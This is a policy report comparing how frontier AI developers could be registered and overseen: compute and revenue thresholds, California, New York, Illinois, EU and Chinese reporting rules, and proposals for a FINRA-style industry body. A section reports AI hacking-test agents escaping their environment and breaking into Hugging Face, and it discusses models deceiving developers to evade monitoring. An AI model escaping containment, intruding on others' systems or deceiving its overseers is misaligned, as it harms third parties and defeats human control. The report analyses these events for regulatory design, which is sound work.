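A laboratory with nothing on the select agent list does not have to register with that programme, whatever else it keeps. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming through the wall of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside were about 1,000 laboratory mice and thousands of vials, a few labelled with names such as HIV. The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was a fugitive from Canada living under a false name and selling fraudulent COVID-19 tests. Lists also miss newly engineered pathogens, as the bird flu experiments showed.

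According to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a 2023 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Zhu and his associates bought pathogens from respected American laboratories. The checks on such purchases are less strict than those on buying fertiliser in bulk.

The list may have covered the Reedley lab, where local officials reported a freezer labelled "Ebola", one of the listed viruses. But the CDC relied on the labels and refused to test any samples, even when local officials offered to pay, so nobody can now establish what Zhu had. In May 2026 a jury convicted him on 12 counts over the COVID-19 tests, according to Think Global Health's *Biosecurity's Blind Spot*.

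On 31 January 2026 police searched a Las Vegas house linked to Zhu and found refrigerators containing vials of unknown liquid (Newsday (2026)). The FBI found that most of the items matched components of medical test kits, and that there were some old influenza samples. Investigators thought the materials might be left over from Reedley or from a medical laboratory that Zhu had planned and abandoned, according to KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab*. The house therefore looks more like a storeroom than a working laboratory, and the FBI's findings do not support the claim in Howell's *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (2026) that Zhu had apparently kept a laboratory running there from custody. The evidence is thin, however, because a Nevada counter-terrorism centre's presentation, SNCTC's *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), lists 1,266 samples and only 15 tests.

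In February 2026, six members of Congress asked for a hearing on a bill written in response to Reedley, according to the Office of Congressman Jim Costa (2026). Howell says the bill would require regular evaluations of high-containment laboratories, the sealed facilities at the top two of four biosafety levels. The Reedley laboratory had neither high containment nor proper ventilation, so these evaluations might have missed it. A register of every private laboratory would have included it if Zhu had obeyed the law. The register would also have included a 17-year-old student's home laboratory in Irvine, California. Think Global Health reports that the FBI and the National Guard responded to the Irvine laboratory that February, and that it turned out to be for cancer research.

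Even a register of high-containment laboratories would be new. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found that there was still no agency responsible for counting them, two years after GAO had raised the problem with Congress. The number of laboratories at the second-highest level registered with the CDC rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, but nobody knew how many were unregistered. CDC officials believed they knew of every laboratory at the highest level, because nobody would pay for one without planning to use listed agents, but GAO pointed to a state laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, that could do its diagnostic work with harmless substitutes and never have to register.

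Some intelligence agencies told the GAO that they would need to know about the unregistered laboratories if there were another anthrax attack, because a scientist could have grown a stolen agent in one of them. In Britain, high-containment laboratories already had to notify the regulator before they started working with pathogens.

### Training compute

Of the possible thresholds for AI, training compute is the most like a weight of plutonium, because the developer can count it and a regulator can partly check it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California's law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's uses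 the same figure. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with a trillion weights reaches 10²⁶ after training on about 17 trillion word fragments.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that no research shows models become especially dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. Supporters of an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, chose the figure to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

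AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a model exactly at the American threshold with only 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, after 27 months. The paper's uncertainty range for the halving time, five to 14 months, would put the wait anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years.

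Computing also gets cheaper. The table assumes that its price halves every two and a half years, and that a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for $2 an hour.

| Years after the law passes | Operations needed to match a model that was at the 10²⁶ line | Cost of matching it | Cost of a new 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $140 million | $140 million |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | $38 million | $106 million |
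| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $10 million | $80 million |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | $2.7 million | $61 million |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | $0.7 million | $46 million |

After three years, an unregistered developer could match the original model for less than $3 million. A 10²⁶ training run would also cost less than half as much as before, so companies well behind the leaders would start to cross the threshold. These figures are rough because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may become cheaper at a different rate.

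Developers have also moved some of the computing from training to use. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before it answers and generally does better with more time. Producing one token, or word fragment, takes about two operations for each weight in a model, so a 500-token answer from a model with 100 billion weights takes 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first produces 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as many operations, and none of them count as training. Suppose training that model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. If it produces two trillion tokens a day for customers, it will use as much computing in 15 days as it did in training.

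The smaller version of o1, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside California's vetoed bill. They also ask whether a model's training total should include the computing used to generate training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. If states answered such questions differently, one might regulate a model that another did not. California's enacted law settles part of this by including the computing used for any later fine-tuning.

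### Revenue, spending and capability

California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to check in audited accounts, and the threshold exempts small companies from these duties. But it can miss a developer that runs for years on investors' money. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product.

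Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing the threshold on research spending instead. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. It could cover a company with no sales, but the company's own accountants would decide which salaries and chips to count. A fixed sum would also become outdated, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls even faster than the amount of computing required.

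Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring the danger itself. For example, a law could cover any model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. But researchers disagree about how to test for some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a bad result leads to regulation, developers have a reason not to run the tests.

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes a registration threshold of 10²⁶ operations, to be replaced later by a capability test. A government agency would set the threshold, because established companies would set it to suit themselves. The agency could also designate newcomers that had clearly structured their business to stay below the threshold. It would help to use compute or spending to decide which developers must submit to testing, and the test results to decide what else they must do,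 so that a developer could not avoid registration by leaving its model untested.

### Companies or models

Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argue that the law should mainly cover large AI companies instead of particular models or uses. They say a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because its manufacturer changes procedures, but a bank's mistake can make a safe product risky overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it and the developer has to keep monitoring it.

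Some risks also come from the company as a whole. An employee might sabotage its security, or a foreign government might steal a training method that works for any model. A developer might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. Each might pass a safety review, but someone could use them together.

A rule for companies also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine models, and the NRC's eight questions about changes to a reactor show how complicated such a definition can become. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require companies to report regularly on any dangerous abilities they had found, and to report whenever they made a decision likely to add substantial risk.

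A company could try to stay below a $1 billion spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that models well behind the frontier may become dangerous. The threshold would miss a small company whose model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example. Even so, they think the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

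The choice depends on what the register is for. If governments mainly want early warning of new dangers, they should watch the companies that spend the most, because those companies are likely to reach new capabilities first, whatever method they use. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a good argument that early warning is perhaps the main purpose for now. If governments want to find every model above a certain level of danger, a fixed spending or compute threshold will fail within a few years. California already mixes the two approaches, since its law covers a company once it trains one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a sensible intermediate step.

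### Open, internal and foreign models

Suppose a start-up spends $280 million on a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations and posts the weights online for free. The compute threshold would cover it, but it may never reach the $500 million revenue threshold, because it gives its product away, and it could stay well below the $1 billion threshold for research spending. A capability test would have to come before release, since nobody can recall the copies. People who download the weights and remove the safeguards would not be on the register. Thomas proposes a register of approved open-weight models, which businesses could deploy only if they declared, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards.

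Another company might keep its best model for its own researchers. The EU's rules for general-purpose models mainly apply once a developer puts a model on the European market, so they could miss this one. California's law applies from the start of training. A spending threshold would also work well, because the company has to pay for the chips whether or not it releases anything. A revenue threshold would work only if the company sold something else. Thomas would require internal models to pass the same safety tests as public ones, so the company would have to give testers access.

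DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows how a foreign company can fall below the compute thresholds. In January 2025 it released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and published the weights. R1 was built on a model that uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb puts that training at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek reported the model size and training data, and a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento could not have checked them against electricity bills in China. Revenue and spending would have been no easier to verify.

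Thomas would forbid American cloud companies to offer any version of a foreign model with secret weights that had not passed the tests, but concedes that determined individuals would still find a way to use such models. Foreign companies register with the SEC because they want to sell shares to Americans. A foreign developer that only posts weights online has much less reason to register, because it may not need anything an American regulator could withhold.

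## Reporting rules that already bind AI developers

California has required AI developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York and Illinois will start requiring the largest developers to register in January 2027. The US federal government had a reporting rule before any of the states, but dropped it. The European Union and China also have filing rules. A developer that sells to customers in the United States or Europe has much more to lose from breaking these rules than one that only posts weights online.

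### The federal rule of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies that were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to, had to report this to the Commerce Department, along with how they protected the model's weights and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

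In September 2024 the department proposed to collect these reports every quarter and to ask about training planned for the next six months. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. None of the state laws that followed requires developers to report what they plan to train.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, puts most of its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must each publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they handle risks from models they use only in-house. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. They may redact trade secrets and security details,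 but they must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

The state's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of report. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

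Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law, so the kind of records requests Edward Hammond used to expose the infections at Texas A&M would not work for them. From January 2027 the office must publish yearly totals with the names removed, but so few companies file reports that it may struggle to give much detail without revealing whose incident it was.

Insiders are therefore an important check. SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company, and must update them monthly on the company's response.

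Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't. Investors who buy Alder's shares in reliance on a false filing can sue, whereas a hospital that relied on a false safety report would have to find another law to sue under.

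California keeps no register of developers. The Office of Emergency Services has to work out for itself which companies should be filing.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, defined reportable incidents more broadly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature agreed to replace most of the text with California's, and Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

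The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further than California's law in two ways. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and it creates a register. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

The statement gives the developer's names, its addresses and three people whom officials can contact. A private company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes, and pays a share of the scheme's running costs. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

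The law gives officials no grounds for refusing a statement because a model looks dangerous, so it requires registration in the SEC's sense, not a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is a stronger deterrent but still a small one for companies of this size.

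The register belongs to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office opened its registration website on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. Both the office and the unit are small. The office made its first full-time hire, a compliance lawyer from an AI security company, only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

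The office can adopt its own rules and may consider asking developers for more information, including what they learn after an incident. It can also share incident reports with other government bodies without making them public. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing them with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

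Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The registration rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* copy New York's almost word for word, except that developers must renew their registration every year and file with the state's emergency management agency. Developers must report incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours.

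From 2028 Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state does. An earlier text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor could see unredacted documents, though the developer could insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor would report on whether the developer had substantially complied and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

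This audit tests whether a developer has done what the law and its own framework require, so a company with an undemanding framework could get a clean report for a dangerous model. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron did with its own. The Illinois text does not provide for a board to inspect auditors.

A developer that operates in all three states could have to report the same event three times. If it learned enough on a Monday morning to believe that a critical incident had happened, its reports to New York and Illinois would be due by Thursday morning, and its report to California more than a week later. Each state may accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, but Congress has not passed one.

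### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a general-purpose model has reached the threshold for systemic risk, or will reach it. The Commission publishes a list of such models. The developer must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

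- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that signs it has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but it still has to obey the Act.

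The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine model developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on July 27, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They prohibit additional practices and give the AI Office a larger supervisory role. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office is now the sole supervisor of both model and product when a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The office also receives serious-incident reports about the products it supervises. It can therefore compare product failures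 with what the developer has told it about the model, without waiting for national regulators to pass the reports on.

### China

China has required algorithm filings since March 2022. A company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file the algorithm's name, purpose and type with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. It must also submit a security self-assessment. The regulator publishes a short description of each algorithm but not the assessment.

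China's rules for generative AI followed in August 2023. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company normally has to pass a security assessment in which officials test the chatbot's answers, largely for political and other banned content. The process works as a licence because a company that fails cannot launch its chatbot, although officials call it a filing. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the process.

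These rules are much better at controlling what a chatbot tells the public than at finding dangerous abilities in a laboratory. They exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. A company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop and report it, but the rules do not require anything like California's quarterly summaries of internal risk.

| Rules | Register or notice | First incident report | Who can read incident reports | Maximum penalty |
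|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | 15 days from discovery | Officials; the public gets yearly totals from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Disclosure statement every two years | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Officials; the public gets yearly totals from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Illinois (from January 2027) | Disclosure statement every year | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Officials; the public gets yearly totals from 2029 | The same as New York |
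| European Union | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Officials | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China | Algorithm filing; assessment before a public chatbot launches | When the company finds illegal content | Officials | 100,000 yuan under the algorithm rules, and suspension of the service |

In all three American states, a developer has only 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

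### Federal action and pending bills

The Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order in December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and announced a task force to challenge conflicting state laws in court, as Spangler notes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so developers still have to prepare for the January deadlines unless a court or Congress intervenes.

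The federal government has since taken some steps towards oversight. An order in June 2026 covered government access to models before release, but made it voluntary. An accord of 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The government also has an AI task force under Jay Clayton, who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Neither the order nor the accord is an act of Congress, and a new president can quickly undo a predecessor's work, as happened with the 2023 order.

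Congress has not passed any of the main AI bills. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the latter would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft and would put government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the NRC puts inspectors in nuclear plants. None of the three would override stronger state laws. A separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their systems, Spangler reports.

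### What the drafters borrowed

The state laws have much in common with securities, nuclear and laboratory rules, but there is little sign that their drafters copied those rules. SB 53's findings mention none of the three sectors. They cite a report on frontier AI that Governor Newsom had commissioned, and the report's historical case studies include tobacco, energy companies and the early internet. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state's House of Representatives, compared AI to automobiles, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald.

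The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline most closely resembles those in data-breach laws, although it also looks like a slower version of the NRC's telephone rule. New York's Department of Financial Services already required banks and insurers to report a cybersecurity incident within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred, and the RAISE Act uses similar wording. Under the Act, the 72 hours also start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so managers cannot gain time by delaying a decision, as they sometimes can under the SEC's rule on cyberattacks.

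New York's register has the clearest link to finance because a financial regulator runs it. But its form was probably adapted from one for another kind of business, since the passage on shareholders refers to "such owner" although the law has not previously called anyone an owner. The 5% figure matches the disclosure threshold for investors in listed companies. Disclosure at that level would identify who controls a private AI company but provide no information about its models.

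The three contacts on New York's form have much less responsibility than a laboratory's responsible official, since even the main contact only has to receive questions from the government.

A developer can be punished for breaking its framework, just as a nuclear company can be punished for breaking its reactor's technical specifications. But a nuclear company needs the NRC's approval to change those specifications, while a developer writes its framework alone and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. *Regulating the Frontier*, the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, defends starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason not to fix technical standards in a statute, but a weaker reason to let a company relax its own commitments without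 approval, since a regulator could review changes to the framework as quickly as the technology required.

The Illinois audit is the closest match to securities law. Like the audits Congress required after Enron, it has an outsider assess a company's internal controls. The September accord is similar in scope. A former SEC chairman leads the federal task force, so securities law may influence federal policy more.

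### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Narayan reports that most of the agents ran on an unreleased internal research model.

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the New York and Illinois laws use the same list:

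- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to produce that behaviour

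The items on stolen weights and loss of control do not apply unless the break-in injured somebody. The item on catastrophic risk probably does not apply either. What happened fits part of the statute's definition of such a risk fairly well, since the definition includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. But the risk must also be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The most natural reading is that harm on that scale has to occur, and a break-in at one company would have to be extraordinarily destructive to cause it.

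The remaining ground for requiring a report is deception. OpenAI could argue that the agents were taking part in a test, but this argument is weak because the test was designed to measure hacking, not whether the agents would deceive OpenAI. It could argue more plausibly that escaping a restricted environment is not the same as deceiving the people who set it up, or that one break-in did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. A cautious company would have reported the incident, but one that wanted to avoid reporting it could probably have found a lawyer to advise that it had no duty to do so.

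California might also have heard about the incident in OpenAI's next quarterly summary, but only if OpenAI had assessed the resulting risk and counted testing as internal use.

Whether the New York and Illinois laws required a report would have been just as uncertain, though their deadline was shorter. New York's original definition, which the state narrowed less than four months before the incident, would probably have required one. It covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including through autonomous behaviour or a failure of safeguards, according to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Its list also included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, according to the National Law Review. An autonomous break-in by agents that were supposed to stay in a test environment fits that description well.

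Under the narrower definition, none of the three states would require a company to report that a foreign government had copied a frontier model's weights if nobody had yet been harmed. A laboratory, by contrast, has to report a missing vial of anthrax immediately. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that damages property. An employee could therefore be legally protected for raising a concern about a theft that the company did not have to report.

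The EU's Act would probably not cover the unreleased model, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. If any of the other agents ran on a model already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would have had to report any serious harm to property. The code of practice asks signatories to track serious incidents throughout a model's life and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI might therefore have owed a report under its voluntary commitment to the code, even if the Act did not clearly require one.

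China's rules on generative AI would not have required a report either, because they exempt research models. The duty would have fallen on the victim, since Chinese companies have generally had four hours to report a major security incident on their own networks since November 2025. Such a report would have alerted the government to the break-in, but the victim might not have known that an AI agent was responsible, or whose it was.

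President Biden's revoked order might have worked better than any of these laws. It required developers to report how their most powerful models performed in safety tests, whether or not anyone was harmed. OpenAI would probably have had to give the Commerce Department the results of the hacking test, and would have struggled to describe them honestly without mentioning the break-in.

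## The proposal for a FINRA-style body for AI

No American law yet requires developers to let outsiders test a frontier model before its release. In 2026 several people proposed having a private body like FINRA do this testing, with funding from the industry and supervision by the federal government.

### From an April article to the December pledges

In April, Harvard law student Mark Thomas (2026) proposed in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Congress make every frontier developer join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The SRO could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary group that then included every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI.

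The government's improvised controls soon made the idea more attractive. In June, Anthropic temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of export controls, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model before release at the government's request. Both companies thought officials had overreacted, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

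Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published late that month, calls its version a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan of his own in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not reviewed it. Nobody had settled how the body would test models, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

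Industry leaders mostly welcomed the proposal. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed Hassabis's idea and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Altman's company, OpenAI, had published a different plan in June, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department.

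The administration has since chosen a looser approach. Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation" in September, according to *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed the September accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 15 October, the White House task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

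In early December the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January. These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company will hire its own auditor and adopt its own standards, so the industry still has no common body that can write rules or punish anyone. Bessent sits on the task force (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), which could still revive his plan.

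### How the body would work

The proposals agree on industry funding and federal oversight but differ on much else. Thomas's second article, from July, has the most detail.

| | Google | Hassabis | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, until a capability test replaces that line | Developers whose models reach set scores on the body's benchmarks | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, until the supervisor replaces that line |
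| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | A levy on companies that supply computing power |
| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | The federal government; no agency named | A new agency in Commerce, built from part of CAISI |
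| Before release | The developer attests that it followed its own safety framework; outside tests may come later | The body reviews the model for up to 30 days, at first voluntarily | The model must pass safety tests, even if only staff will use it |
| Sanctions | Not specified | Exclusion from the US market, once testing is compulsory | Extra tests or monitoring by the body; suspensions and large fines by the supervisor |
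| Foreign models | Mutual recognition of approvals between countries | The same tests, whatever the country | The same tests, but foreign developers get no vote |

Thomas's April article gives an example of how such a body would act. A developer's new model scores above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer must then run further safety tests and fix or hold back the model if the results are bad. If it releases the model anyway, the body can suspend the model and fine the company, and the supervising agency can sue if the body does nothing.

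Hassabis wrote that the review period would last "up to 30 days", although Kahn describes it as at least 30 days. A developer that handed over its model a week before release would therefore comply. Google's proposed audits would initially check only whether a company had followed its own framework, and the company could correct problems before the auditor finished the report. Only the FARO would receive the report, whereas the Illinois audits will be partly public.

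The industry might also write a single set of rules and then stop. Thomas would let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the response was inadequate. The SEC can already rewrite FINRA's rules, though it rarely does.

The argument for this design has four premises: developers have most of the expertise; an industry-funded body could hire those experts and write rules faster than an agency; compulsory membership would stop careful companies from losing out to careless ones; and federal supervision would prevent the industry from taking over its regulator.

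### Expertise, pay and speed

A government can find serious problems in AI models, although developers know things that outsiders cannot easily learn, such as how they trained a model and which safety tests they dropped. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) cites tests by a British government institute which found that frontier models may use unauthorised means to pursue long-term goals. Outside testers often lack access, however. Companies now grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations). Congress could compel access for a government agency as easily as for a private body.

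The argument about pay is better. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 150 would cost $150 million. The industry could easily afford that, since FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion. Thomas concedes that Congress could let a public agency pay such salaries and charge the industry for them, but doubts that it ever would.

However, a regulator can offer high pay without giving industry seats on its board. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect auditors, is a private non-profit funded by fees. The SEC appoints all its members, and for years they were each paid more than $500,000 a year. Google's paper lists this board among its models, although it is a precedent for hiring experts without letting the regulated companies help govern.

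Hassabis wants to update the tests every quarter. The SEC has up to 240 days to rule on a major FINRA rule, and under the same limit the third update would be due before the supervisor had to rule on the first. Thomas proposes letting changes to tests take effect immediately while the supervisor keeps the power to suspend them. That works for replacing an outdated set of questions, but a new pass mark that kept a finished model off the market would be a much bigger decision, and the developer would want someone to review it before it took effect.

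Making rules faster also helps only if someone knows what to test. Nguyen and colleagues point out that researchers have no settled method for assessing frontier models, and that a model's certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. They suggest certifying how companies test and monitor their models, and describing early results as provisional.

### Whether careful companies would stop losing out

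A developer that spends longer on testing releases its model later and may lose customers. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new releases, saying it made little sense to keep one while competitors were "blazing ahead". The pressure is real, though companies also have an interest in blaming competitors for such decisions. If every developer had to pass the same tests, none could get ahead by skipping them.

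This removes the penalty only up to the legal minimum. If the rules required three weeks of testing and one developer thought ten were necessary, it would still release its model seven weeks after a competitor that did the minimum. A body with weak rules would therefore change little.

A voluntary body would change even less, because the companies most willing to cut corners could stay out. Kahn quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who accepts the practical reasons for starting with volunteers but says there must be "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends a voluntary start by noting that Congress did not require most brokers to join an SRO until 1983. That was 44 years after FINRA's predecessor registered, so the precedent offers little reassurance to anyone worried about the next few years.

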